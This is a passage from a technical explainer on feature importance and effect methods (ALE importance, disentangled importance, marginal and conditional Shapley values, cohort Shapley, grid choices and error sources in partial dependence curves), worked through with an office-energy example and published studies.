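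With both coefficients equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the joint score is 3.8, while removing either feature alone gives only 0.19. The joint score can't be calculated from the individual scores. In the ten-feature formula, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would together have a conditional importance of about 0.63, well above the 0.375 of the top-ranked single feature, $x_{10}$.

Grouping also works without retraining. The analyst applies the same shuffle to both columns, so each pair of values stays together. This creates no impossible combinations within the group, but it can still create them between the group and other features.

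The main difficulty is choosing which features to group. Ten features form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, and three or more features may duplicate one another. A joint score also doesn't show which feature in the group the model uses.

### Importance from accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley build individual scores from the small differences used in ALE curves. Their simplest score is the variance of the ALE curve over the observations. In the office data, with bins of 0 to 2 and 2 to 8 running hours, the average differences are 4 and 12 kWh. The uncentred curve is therefore at 4 kWh for three of the days and 16 kWh for the other two, which gives a standard deviation of 5.9 kWh, compared with 1.9 kWh for temperature. Running hours, which had a conditional importance of zero, now score much higher than temperature.

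The variance of an ALE curve leaves out most interaction effects, because the curve averages the differences within each bin. Zhu and Apley include these effects by keeping the differences separate. They join one difference from each bin into a path and add up the differences along it, which gives one curve per path. The score is the variance over all the curves and all the observed values of the feature. If the feature has no interactions, all the curves coincide and the score equals the variance of the ALE curve.

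The result depends on which differences are joined into the same path. One version joins the smallest difference from each bin into one path, the second smallest into another, and so on. This exaggerates the score when the model's predictions are jagged, as in a random forest, because random bumps of the same sign add up. To correct this, Zhu and Apley developed a version that joins observations with similar values of the other features, particularly those that interact with the feature being scored.

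The following table gives the square roots of these scores for the four-feature simulation in which ordinary permutation of a random forest had reversed the order of $x_2$ and $x_3$.

| Feature | True formula | Neural network | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| $x_2$ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| $x_3$ | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

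$x_2$ now scores well above $x_3$ in all three models. In the simulation with 100 neural networks, the most uneven pair of scores was 0.20 and 0.38, compared with 0.20 and 0.93 under permutation.

On the bike-rental data, the feature for whether a day was a working day had an ALE score of only 0.09 without interactions but 0.56 with them. The difference came from an interaction with the hour, since the morning and evening peaks disappear on days off. Calculating the ALE scores took about three seconds per feature, while 50 repetitions of ordinary permutation took between ten seconds and a minute.

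Borgonovo and colleagues had less success with two other scores based on ALE. One averages the squared differences across bins, so its size depends on bin width, and its values and ranking were far from the true conditional importance. The other averages squared slopes. Even at a correlation of 0.9, it gave the correlated pair the same score as the three independent features. That is an error if the target is conditional importance, but Zhu and Apley want this result because all five features have the same coefficient.

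Like ALE curves, these scores depend on which of several equivalent formulas the model has learned. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, a model could learn $10x_1-9x_2$ instead of $x_1$. The ALE variances would then be 100 and 81 times the variance of $x_1$, although the two effects almost cancel. The pair's joint score is the same for both formulas, so high ALE scores for two near-duplicates should be checked against it.

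### Disentangled importance

Du and colleagues try to divide shared information among the features that contain it. Their method, disentangled feature importance, has three steps. It first transforms the features into the same number of independent variables, called latent variables, moving the data as little as possible on average. It then calculates the conditional importance of each latent variable, which correlation can't shrink because the latent variables are independent. Finally, it passes these scores back to the original features:

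$$\phi_l = \sum_{j} E\left[\mathrm{Var}\big(\eta(Z)\mid Z_{-j}\big)\left(\frac{\partial S_l(Z)}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\eta(Z)$ is the expected outcome given the latent variables $Z$, and $S_l(Z)$ is the expected value of feature $l$ given $Z$. A feature scores highly if it changes strongly with latent variables that matter for the outcome.

The method does not require a new model for each feature or a sampler for each conditional distribution. It also avoids extrapolation because it estimates $\eta$ as a weighted average of the model's predictions for training observations.

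For linear functions of normal features, the scores match a decomposition of explained variance that Genizi published in 1993. The next table compares the methods in that case, for two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9 and a model that has learned the formula exactly. The table shows half of each permutation and conditional replacement score, so that all the scores are on the same scale.

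| Method | Scores if $f=x_1+x_2$ | Scores if $f=x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional replacement or refitting | 0.19 and 0.19 | 0.19 and 0 |
| Removing both features | 3.8 jointly | 1 jointly |
| ALE variance | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 1.9 and 1.9 | 0.60 and 0.40 |

In the last column, disentangled importance gives $x_2$ a score of 0.40, although the formula doesn't contain it. Du and colleagues intend this, since $x_2$ carries much of the same signal as $x_1$, and they warn against using the scores to select features. But scoring correlated inputs this way makes the method unsuitable for finding out which of them a particular model uses.

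The scores also depend on the chosen transformation. As the correlation approaches 1, Genizi's formula gives each of the two features half of the explained variance. But in the example with exact duplicates, Du and colleagues use one latent variable for the shared signal and another for pure noise, and each feature receives all of the explained variance. They describe the method as a family of measures and recommend reporting the transformation's settings with the scores.

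## Shapley values and the dispute over describing the model or the data

Importance scores and effect curves describe a model over a whole dataset, but someone refused a loan wants an explanation of one prediction. Shapley values explain a single prediction by giving each feature a share of the difference between that prediction and the average one. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members, and they are now one of the most popular ways to explain a prediction model. Analysts disagree about how to calculate them when features depend on one another.

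### Shapley values from partial dependence

The calculation starts with no features known, so the best guess is the average prediction. The analyst then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. These changes depend on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni j}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

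Here $d$ is the number of features, the sum runs over every set $S$ of features that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known.

Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, players who always contribute the same get the same, and the values for two games added together are the sums of the values for each. But the proof takes $v$ as given, and anyone explaining a prediction model has to choose it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that the choices in use give very different results, so the proof doesn't single out one explanation.

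The common choice is the marginal version, which other papers call interventional. It gives the features in $S$ the values of the observation $x$ that the analyst wants to explain, and takes all the other features from a background sample:

$$v(S) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f\big(x_S,\,x_{i,-S}\big)$$

For a single feature this is the PD function, and for a larger set it is a PD function of several features. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) compute Shapley values from the PD functions of all the subsets.

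Day E in the office data has a temperature of 40 degrees, eight running hours and a prediction of 26 kWh. The average prediction is 10 kWh. Partial dependence is 14 kWh at 40 degrees and 18 kWh at eight running hours. Temperature therefore adds 14 − 10 = 4 kWh if it comes first and 26 − 18 = 8 kWh if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average, 6 kWh. Running hours add 8 kWh if they come first and 12 kWh if they come second, so their Shapley value is 10 kWh. The two values add up to 16 kWh, the difference between the prediction for day E and the average prediction.

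Shapley values need far more artificial points than a PD curve does. The calculation of the 14 kWh value already uses three imaginary days, on which the temperature was 40 degrees but the equipment ran for two hours or not at all. With 13 features, there are 8,190 ways to take some values from one observation and the rest from another, and a full calculation uses all of them for every background observation. But each artificial point combines only two real observations, so features taken from the same observation still fit together.

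None of this matters much for a linear model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a feature's marginal Shapley value for such a model as $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, its coefficient times its deviation from its mean. As with permutation importance, this value does not depend on correlations between features.

### The house valued at −1000

When a model includes interactions between features, the artificial points can greatly affect its Shapley values. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated Shapley values for their Boston Housing regression with products of features, the model whose error had risen so much when a single column was shuffled. House 63 had a recorded value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, but the Shapley value of the property tax for this prediction was 448.

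Shapley values have to add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, which here is about −16.5. The values for the other 12 features must therefore total about −465. Across the dataset, the values for highway access were as low as about −400.

Borgonovo and colleagues looked at the individual predictions behind the 448. Several were far outside the range of real house values, and one was about −1000, or minus one million dollars. These extreme predictions probably came from combining the house's other features with another area's tax rate. Restoring the house's own tax rate would return the prediction to a normal level, and the calculation would attribute that huge rise to tax. The neural network and the random forest trained on the same data showed little effect of this kind overall.

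### Averaging over observations that share the known values

The conditional version, also called observational, replaces the PD function with the average prediction for observations that really have the known values:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

No other day had day E's temperature, so revealing temperature first raises the expected prediction from 10 to 26 kWh. Revealing running hours first raises it to 18, the average prediction for days A and E, when the equipment ran for eight hours. Temperature now adds 16 when revealed first and 8 when revealed second, so its Shapley value is 12. Running hours add 8 or 0, so their value is 4. The next table also includes day C, when the temperature was 20 degrees, the equipment stayed off and the prediction was 2 kWh.

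| Day | Gap to explain (kWh) | Marginal: $T$ and $H$ | Conditional: $T$ and $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 16 | 6 and 10 | 12 and 4 |
| C | −8 | 0 and −8 | −4 and −4 |

When the equipment is off, the model predicts 2 kWh at any temperature, and the marginal version gives temperature no credit on day C. The conditional version gives it half the credit because a reading of 20 degrees is enough to tell that the equipment was off.

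The disagreement is clearest when a model ignores a feature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the function $f=x_1$, where $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The marginal version attributes all 0.5 to $x_1$. In the conditional version, whichever feature is added first determines the prediction and gets the full 0.5, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

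A near copy gives almost the same result. If the two features are standardised normal variables with correlation $\rho$, observing $x_2$ alone gives an expected prediction of $\rho x_2$, and observing both gives $x_1$. The conditional values are therefore

$$\phi_1 = x_1-\tfrac12\rho x_2, \qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\rho x_2$$

For an observation with both features equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the conditional Shapley values are 0.55 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$. The marginal values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, whatever the correlation.

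Many users of Shapley values have encountered both versions without knowing it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who popularised the method in 2017 with the SHAP software package, defined the values by conditional expectations. These were hard to compute, so the package treated the features as independent and computed the marginal version as an approximation.

### Crediting only what the model uses

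Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a model. Temperature influences how long the equipment runs in the real office, but the temperature entered into the model has no influence on the running time entered, since anyone can enter 20 degrees and eight hours. The output depends only on those two numbers. Setting one input therefore leaves the joint distribution of the others unchanged, and Pearl's formula for an intervention becomes the PD function. Unlike Zhao and Hastie's use of the formula, this one requires no assumptions about confounding, because it concerns only what causes the model's output.

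They support the argument with experiments on linear models, using simulated normal data and recordings from smartphone sensors. They took $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$ as the correct answer, and the marginal values came closer to it than the conditional ones. But this is the formula for the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison could hardly have favoured the conditional version, and their case depends on the causal argument.

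Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position from a condition they call Dummy, which requires that a feature the model never uses gets zero credit. Shapley's similar condition applies to $v$ instead, giving zero to a player who never changes it. In the conditional version, $v$ can change when an unused feature becomes known. When they fitted a regression to data on 442 diabetes patients, the model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version still gave credit to the other seven. An auditor who saw credit for a protected attribute might wrongly conclude that the model used it.

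The conditional version can get the direction of an effect wrong. In another of their examples, the model is $100x_1+x_2$, and the combinations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always raises the prediction by 1, but when $x_1=1$, it lowers the conditional Shapley value of $x_2$ from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because $x_2=0$ occurs only when $x_1=1$, so it indicates a high prediction.

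Estimation is also a problem. If an observation shares none of its values with any other, any one feature is enough to identify it. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same Shapley value, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi tried treating values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other as equal, but the results changed with the threshold, and they found no clear way to choose it.

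They accept that their preferred method, which takes all replacement values from a single reference input (the baseline), tends to create unrealistic mixtures, such as photographs with some pixels blacked out.

### Rejecting impossible inputs

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Janzing and colleagues found the marginal version accurate for linear models. These findings are compatible because the two papers measure accuracy against different targets, with Aas and colleagues treating the conditional values as the true ones. Neither set of experiments can show which target is better.

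The stronger argument against the marginal version is that it evaluates the model where no data lie. Aas and colleagues make this objection, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, and also object that the marginal version gives highly correlated features implausibly large values. House 63 lies where there are no data. If nobody will ever own such a house, a prediction of −1000 for it seems irrelevant to why the real house got 6.0.

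An example from Mase and colleagues sharpens the objection. Their function takes three yes-or-no features and returns 1 for yes, yes, no and 0 for every other combination. That first combination is impossible, so the prediction is 0 for everyone. The other seven combinations are equally common. For a person with three noes, the marginal version still gives the third feature 1/21 and the other two −1/42 each, because it puts that person's third answer into the record of someone with three yeses, which creates the impossible case. The conditional version gives all three features zero.

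Avoiding such inputs requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Aas and colleagues draw values for the unknown features from a normal distribution or a Gaussian copula, or give more weight to observations close to the one they are explaining. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and generate similar examples. Mase and colleagues also worry about impossible data, but point out that how realistic the generated examples are depends on how good the autoencoder is.

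Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, conclude that both versions of Shapley values have serious problems, because the conditional version needs additional modelling and the marginal version needs predictions outside the data distribution. They take this as a reason to doubt Shapley values as measures of importance in general.

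### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues think marginal and conditional Shapley values are useful for different purposes. Their first example is a bank deciding on loans, for which they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

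For a linear model, though, setting a feature to its average changes the prediction by exactly its marginal value, so the marginal ranking was almost bound to do better. The comparison is still informative, because applicants who followed the conditional ranking would spend effort on features the model doesn't use, without changing their predicted risk. For loans, Sundararajan and Najmi also suggest giving the baseline the applicant's own age and other fixed attributes, so that only features the applicant can change receive credit.

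In the second example, the goal is to find which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, and it may pick the wrong one. The conditional ranking spread the credit across each group and included more of the 40 genes, however many top-ranked genes were counted.

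The marginal version also found more of them when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a regression that itself divides weight among correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation had taken six hours. An analyst who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than to change the explanation method.

Two papers try to avoid choosing between the model and the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. In the near-copy example, all of the 0.45 for $x_2$ comes from dependence. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies each prediction by the probability density of its input, so impossible points contribute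 nothing. The values then add up to a difference in the product of prediction and density, which is harder to explain to an applicant than a difference in predicted risk. A feature the model doesn't use gets zero only if the density doesn't depend on it either.

### When predictions away from the data are useful

A model may later receive an unusual combination of inputs. No day in the office data combines 20 degrees with eight running hours, but a faulty thermostat could cause one. A manager who relies on the model to set budgets or raise alarms would want to know what it predicts for such a day. The prediction also matters when a clerk's typing error records a man as pregnant, because a deployed model may receive that input even though it is impossible in the world. Liu and colleagues agree that behaviour outside the training data can be of interest when the aim is to understand the model.

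The lack of overlap that Zhao described is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the world rather than the model. The model does predict 18 kWh for the day with the faulty thermostat, but the office might actually use 12 or 30.

Mase and colleagues call permutation importance a "one way diagnostic". If scrambling a feature barely affects accuracy even at strange inputs, the model probably doesn't rely on it, but a large loss of accuracy is ambiguous because it may come from extrapolation. A large marginal Shapley value is ambiguous for the same reason until the analyst has checked the predictions behind it, as with house 63.

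Evaluating a model away from its data is least suitable when its builder has a reason to deceive. Mase and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Slack and coauthors built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved harmlessly on the artificial points used by SHAP and a related method, LIME. Both methods then made the models look fair. An explanation that uses only real observations isn't open to this trick.

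### Cohort Shapley

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, designed such an explanation, called cohort Shapley. It is a conditional version that needs no model of the features' distribution. An analyst calculates it as follows:

1. For each feature, decide which values count as similar to the value of the target, the observation to be explained.
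2. For each set of features $S$, find the cohort, which is every observation similar to the target on all the features in $S$.
3. Take the average prediction over the cohort as $v(S)$.
4. Apply the Shapley formula.

The cohort always contains the target, so it is never empty. The method needs the predictions but not the model, so researchers can study a proprietary system from its published output.

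Mase and colleagues did this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They had predictions for 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, but no access to the algorithm, which did not use race as an input. The cohort Shapley value of race for the prediction was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White one. They also applied the method to the errors (actual minus predicted reoffending). Race lowered this difference by an average of 3.6 percentage points for Black defendants and raised it by 5.4 for White defendants, so Black defendants reoffended less often than predicted and White defendants more often.

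The marginal version would have given race zero by definition, since the algorithm does not use it. But a nonzero value can't show how race is connected with the predictions. Mase and colleagues cite another analysis that found no evidence that COMPAS scores depended on race except through age and criminal history. They also think the dataset is probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits. The method can also fail to expose a protected attribute when a close proxy, such as a postcode, is among the features, because the proxy shares the credit and makes the attribute look less important.

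The main drawback of cohort Shapley is that someone has to define similarity, and the results can depend heavily on the definition. If only equal values count as similar, the method gives the conditional values above for day E, 12 kWh for temperature and 4 kWh for running hours. If temperatures within 10 degrees count as similar, day D joins the temperature cohort, whose average prediction drops from 26 to 16.5. The Shapley values become 7.25 for temperature and 8.75 for running hours, which reverses their ranking even though the model and the data are the same. With a range of 20 degrees, the values become 4.8 and 11.2.

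Mase and colleagues admit that this choice is a burden, but prefer it to an autoencoder because people can inspect it and argue about it one feature at a time. They cite earlier statistical work that found little gain from dividing a continuous variable into more than five or ten groups. Cohorts also shrink as the number of known features grows, so some averages use very few observations. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ cohorts, so analysts have to sample feature orders when $d$ is large.

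TreeSHAP is a fast method for computing Shapley values for decision trees. The variant in the popular packages XGBoost and LightGBM uses only values observed in the training data and takes its cohorts from the leaves of the tree. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the features are dependent, this variant can give different Shapley values for two trees whose predictions are identical everywhere, so the values depend on how the software built the tree. The values also need not approach the marginal Shapley values as the data grow.

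### Credit for unused features

Recent work has not settled whether a feature the model does not use should receive credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) does not recommend either marginal or conditional Shapley values for every purpose. It connects marginal values with debugging and conditional values with predictive importance under the observed distribution. Liu and colleagues side with Janzing and colleagues and use only partial-dependence functions.

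Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, call such credit a serious issue even for analysts who want to learn about the data. They consider Shapley effects, a global counterpart of conditional Shapley values that defines $v(S)$ as the share of the variance that the features in $S$ explain. If $f=x_1$ and an unused feature $x_2$ has correlation $\rho$ with $x_1$, the Shapley effect of $x_2$ is $\rho^2/2$. At $\rho=0.9$, this is 0.405, the same share that disentangled importance gives $x_2$.

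A feature with a tiny influence can also get a large Shapley effect. Cho and Joseph use the formula $x_1+x_2+0.001x_3$ with standardised normal features, where $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$ and $x_2$ is independent of both. The Shapley effect of $x_3$ is 20% of the total. In the extreme case where many unused features are exact copies of the useful ones, each of the $p$ features gets $1/p$, so the share of each useful feature approaches zero as the number of copies grows.

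Their method builds on proportional marginal effects, which Herin and coauthors proposed in 2024. These give each order of the features a different weight instead of averaging all orders equally. With only two features, the result is simple:

$$\mathrm{PME}_1 = \frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}, \qquad \mathrm{PME}_2=\frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}$$

where $c_j$ is the conditional importance of feature $j$. An unused near copy has a conditional importance of zero, so it gets no credit. The original gets all of it, including the part it shares with the copy. In the example with three features, the share of $x_3$ falls from 0.20 to 0.0000005.

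With noisy data, an estimate of $c_j$ is rarely exactly zero. Cho and Joseph therefore first select the features that seem to affect the outcome, then calculate shares only for these and set the rest to zero. This also saves computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature.

The method fails when two features are exact copies. Both conditional importances are then zero and the definition splits the credit equally, so an unused $x_2$ goes from no credit at a correlation of 0.999 to half the credit at a correlation of 1. Finding out which copy the model uses requires access to the model, and it means changing one copy without the other, which creates an input that never occurs in the data.

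## Choosing the values to substitute: observed values, quantiles or an even grid

Marginal and conditional Shapley values differ because they average over different inputs. An explanation's target distribution is the distribution of inputs it is meant to average over. Software can run a model on only a limited number of inputs, so it also needs a sampling scheme, a rule for drawing points from the target. Analysts often choose both by accepting a default grid, which may represent a target they would not have chosen.

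### The target distribution and the sampling scheme

A PD curve is computed using values of the varied feature from a grid and values of all the other features from the background sample. The curve's height at one grid value does not depend on the other grid values. The grid matters more when an analyst summarizes the curve as a single number, such as its standard deviation, to compare the strength of several features.

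In the office example, PD for running hours is $2+2H$, because the average temperature is 20 degrees. The standard deviation of this curve depends on the target distribution of running hours. It is 6.7 kWh over the five recorded days, and would be 4.6 kWh if all running times between 0 and 8 hours were equally likely.

A grid of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours gives 5.7 kWh, a poor estimate of 4.6 because the grid puts too much weight on the two ends. A grid of 101 evenly spaced values gives 4.7. Adding more evenly spaced values would not bring the estimate to 6.7 unless the analyst also weighted each value by how often it occurs in the data.

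Choices about the background sample, the rows over which predictions are averaged, can also change either what the curve estimates or only how noisy it is. The *partial_dependence* function in scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, accepts a weight for each row. An analyst whose survey contains too few young people can use the weights to make the average represent the whole population, which changes what the curve estimates. The R package DALEX averages over 100 randomly chosen rows by default, according to its documentation page *Dataset Level Variable Profile as Partial Dependence or Accumulated Local Dependence Explanations*. This makes the curve noisier but doesn't change what it estimates.

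### Eleven values for a feature with an outlier

Suppose a feature has 100 observed values, with 99 spread evenly from 0 to 10 and one at 100. An analyst wants a partial-dependence curve with 11 points.

| Source of the values | Values | Points in the gap between 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Even grid | 0, 10, 20, …, 90, 100 | 8 |
| Quantiles | 0, 1.0, 2.0, …, 9.1, 100 | 0 |
| Random observed values | usually 11 values between 0 and 10 | 0 |

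The even grid has eight points where the feature has no data and only two, 0 and 10, for the range that contains 99% of the observations. If the predictions rose until 5 and fell back to their starting level at 10, the curve would miss the peak.

Independence between features would not help, as with the skewed incomes described earlier, because the model extrapolates at these values for every row of the background sample. An average over the whole grid would give the eight points 73% of the weight.

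Quantiles follow the data, but they can fall in a gap because software interpolates between neighbouring observations. With 101 quantiles instead of 11, the 99th percentile in this example would be 10.9, which no observation has. Quantiles also coincide when many observations share a value, which leaves fewer distinct points than the analyst asked for.

A quantile curve can mislead readers near the outlier because plotting software usually joins the points with straight lines. The line from 9.1 to 100 takes up 91% of the plot's width, although the model made no predictions between those two values. Ending the curve at 10 would be less misleading.

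Randomly drawn observed values work better for averages over the data, such as permutation importance, than for curves, because a small draw covers the range unevenly and changes from one run to the next. Eleven values drawn without repeats would include the outlier only 11% of the time.

Molnar and colleagues recommend quantiles or randomly drawn observed values over an even grid. Both keep the feature's own distribution approximately intact.

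### Dependence remains whichever values the analyst uses

The five temperatures in the office data are evenly spaced and each occurs once, so an even grid of five temperatures, their quantiles and the observed values are the same five numbers. All three choices therefore produce the imaginary day with 20 degrees and eight running hours.

An even grid can put more artificial points outside the training data than observed values or quantiles do. In the earlier example of two standardised normal features with a correlation of 0.9, substituting observed values or quantiles for the first feature and leaving the second unchanged puts about 35% of the artificial points outside the ellipse that contains 99% of the real data, the same share as after a shuffle. With a fine even grid from −3 to 3, the share is about 59%, because extreme values are as common on the grid as ordinary ones, and fewer observed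 values of the second feature are plausible alongside them. Limiting the even grid to the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile brings the share back to about 35%.

The R package pdp can restrict a two-feature grid to the convex hull of the observed pairs, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, according to r-universe's *Introduction to pdp*. This restriction would remove the empty corners around a diagonal band, but not the empty middle of a U. In the office data, 20 degrees with eight running hours is on the edge of the hull, halfway between days A and E, so the grid could still include it. The restriction is also based only on the two features in the plot.

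### The case for an even grid

The equal steps of an even grid make a curve easier to read, since a steeper segment always means a larger change between points. They also make several models easy to compare on the same values.

An even grid can also show how a model behaves in sparse ranges. Suppose a decision tree in the outlier example gives one prediction for the 99 ordinary observations and another for the outlier. Tree software commonly places the split halfway between the neighbouring values, here at 55. The even grid produces a curve that is flat up to 50 and jumps before 60. The quantile curve slopes gradually from 9.1 to 100 and gives the wrong prediction everywhere between those two points.

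An analyst who expects the model to receive values of 40 or 70 after deployment needs to know about that jump. But the jump's position comes from the software's convention and does not show where the actual outcome changes.

A practical compromise is to draw the curve on an even grid and mark where the observations lie. The pdp package can add marks at the feature's minimum, maximum and deciles. An average or importance score combines all the points into one number, so readers can't discount those far from the data. For these summaries, observed values or quantiles are safer if the goal is to describe the model over the data distribution.

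### Software defaults

Packages differ in the values they use. DALEX computes PD curves at up to 101 quantiles (R Documentation, *Ceteris Paribus Profiles aka Individual Variable Profiles*). For ICE curves, which each show a single observation, it uses an even grid by default (R Documentation, *predict_profile*), so it can evaluate the two kinds of curve at different values. PDPbox, a Python package, uses ten percentiles.

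The next table applies these defaults to the feature with 99 values from 0 to 10 and one at 100.

| Package | Default values | Points in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 100 evenly spaced, from the 5th to the 95th percentile | 0 |
| pdp | up to 51 evenly spaced, over the whole range | 44 |
| DALEX, PD curve | up to 101 quantiles | 1 |
| DALEX, single observation | up to 101 evenly spaced | 89 |
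| PDPbox | 10 percentiles | 0 |

The percentile limits in scikit-learn avoid the gap by excluding the highest and lowest 5% of observations, including the outlier. This works only if outliers are rare enough. If 6% of the values in a larger dataset were near 100, the 95th percentile would also be near 100, and about 90 of the 100 grid points would fall in the gap. Since version 1.7, scikit-learn has also let users supply their own values, and pdp has options for using quantiles and trimming outliers. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.partial_dependence module*, which also offers evenly spaced points with percentile limits, warns that PD estimates are less reliable at extreme values with few observations.

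The R package iml draws ALE curves by default, with a default grid size of 20, according to its CRAN manual. *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features* notes that the package places the bin edges at quantiles. With 20 bins in the outlier example, however, the last bin would run from 9.6 to 100 and contain five observations. ALE would then use predictions for four ordinary observations as if their value were 100, a large change of the kind it normally avoids.

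Defaults for the background sample also vary. The Python toolbox PiML uses 2,000 rows of the training data, according to SelfExplainML's *PDP (Partial Dependence Plot)*, while DALEX uses 100. Whether 100 rows are enough, and whether they should come from the training data, depends on what causes the error in a curve.

### Four sources of error in an effect curve

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the error of PD and ALE curves into four parts. They compare the curve that an analyst computes from a trained model $\hat f$ with the curve that the same method would give for the true function $f$. For PD at a value $v$, the mean squared error over repeated training and repeated background samples is

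$$E\Big[\big(\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}(v)-\mathrm{PD}_{f}(v)\big)^2\Big] = \big(B_{\text{model}}+B_{\text{est}}\big)^2 + V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{est}}$$

Model bias, $B_{\text{model}}$, is the error that remains after averaging over many trained models. For PD it equals the bias of the predictions, averaged over the other features:

$$B_{\text{model}} = E_{X_{-j}}\Big[E_{\hat f}\big[\hat f(v,X_{-j})\big]-f(v,X_{-j})\Big]$$

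For every value $v$, the outer average uses the whole distribution of the other features. It therefore gives full weight to the empty corners of the feature space, and the model's systematic errors there become part of the curve. For ALE, the corresponding term contains only the biases in the small differences between predictions, averaged over observations in the same bin.

Model variance, $V_{\text{model}}$, is the variation between curves from models trained on different datasets. For PD, it can't exceed the average variance of the individual predictions over the same combinations of features. Disagreement between neural networks away from the data adds to the error through this term.

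Estimation bias, $B_{\text{est}}$, comes from the data used to compute the curve. For PD it is zero on held-out data but could arise on training data, because the model was fitted to those rows. ALE has further estimation biases from bin width and empty bins.

Estimation variance, $V_{\text{est}}$, is the sampling noise from using a limited number of rows:

$$V_{\text{est}} = \frac1n\,E_{\hat f}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(v,X_{-j})\big)\Big]$$

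where $n$ is the number of rows in the background sample and the variance is that of the heights of the ICE curves at $v$. In the office example, the five ICE curves at 20 degrees have heights of 18, 6, 2, 6 and 18 kWh, with a variance of 44.8. If a large population of days had the same spread, a curve from 100 random days would have a standard error of 0.67 kWh at that temperature, and one from 2,000 days would have a standard error of 0.15 kWh.

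Much of this noise only shifts the whole curve up or down. Heiß and colleagues show that once each curve is centred on its own average, estimation variance comes entirely from interactions. In a model without interactions, all the ICE curves are parallel, and a single row would give the correct centred PD curve. In the office example, the centred ICE curves have a variance of 11.2 at 40 degrees, so the standard error with 100 days falls to 0.33 kWh.

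For ALE, each step of the curve averages only the observations in one bin. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the differences in bin $k$ and $n_k$ the number of observations there, the main part of the estimation variance is

$$\sum_{k\le k(v)} E\left[\frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k}\right]$$

With $K$ bins of equal size, each $n_k$ is $n/K$, so the noise is proportional to $K/n$ instead of $1/n$. The random allocation of observations to bins adds a smaller term.

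In a smooth model, adding bins increases the variance less than the factor $K/n$ suggests. Doubling the number of bins halves the size of each difference, which cuts its variance to a quarter. Each bin then has half as many observations, and there are twice as many bins, so the total variance stays about the same. In a tree-based model, predictions change in jumps that keep their full size however narrow the bins are. If the size of a jump depends on other features, doubling the number of bins doubles the variance.

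Heiß and colleagues checked the rates by computing curves directly from a known function, using 10 to a million observations. For a feature with interactions, the PD error fell at roughly $1/n$. The ALE error was closer to $K/n$ in small samples and approached $1/n$ in large ones. For a feature without interactions, the PD error was negligible at every sample size, while the ALE error dropped sharply once there were about as many observations as bins.

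### What the simulations found

The main simulations used three known functions, one of them with correlated features:

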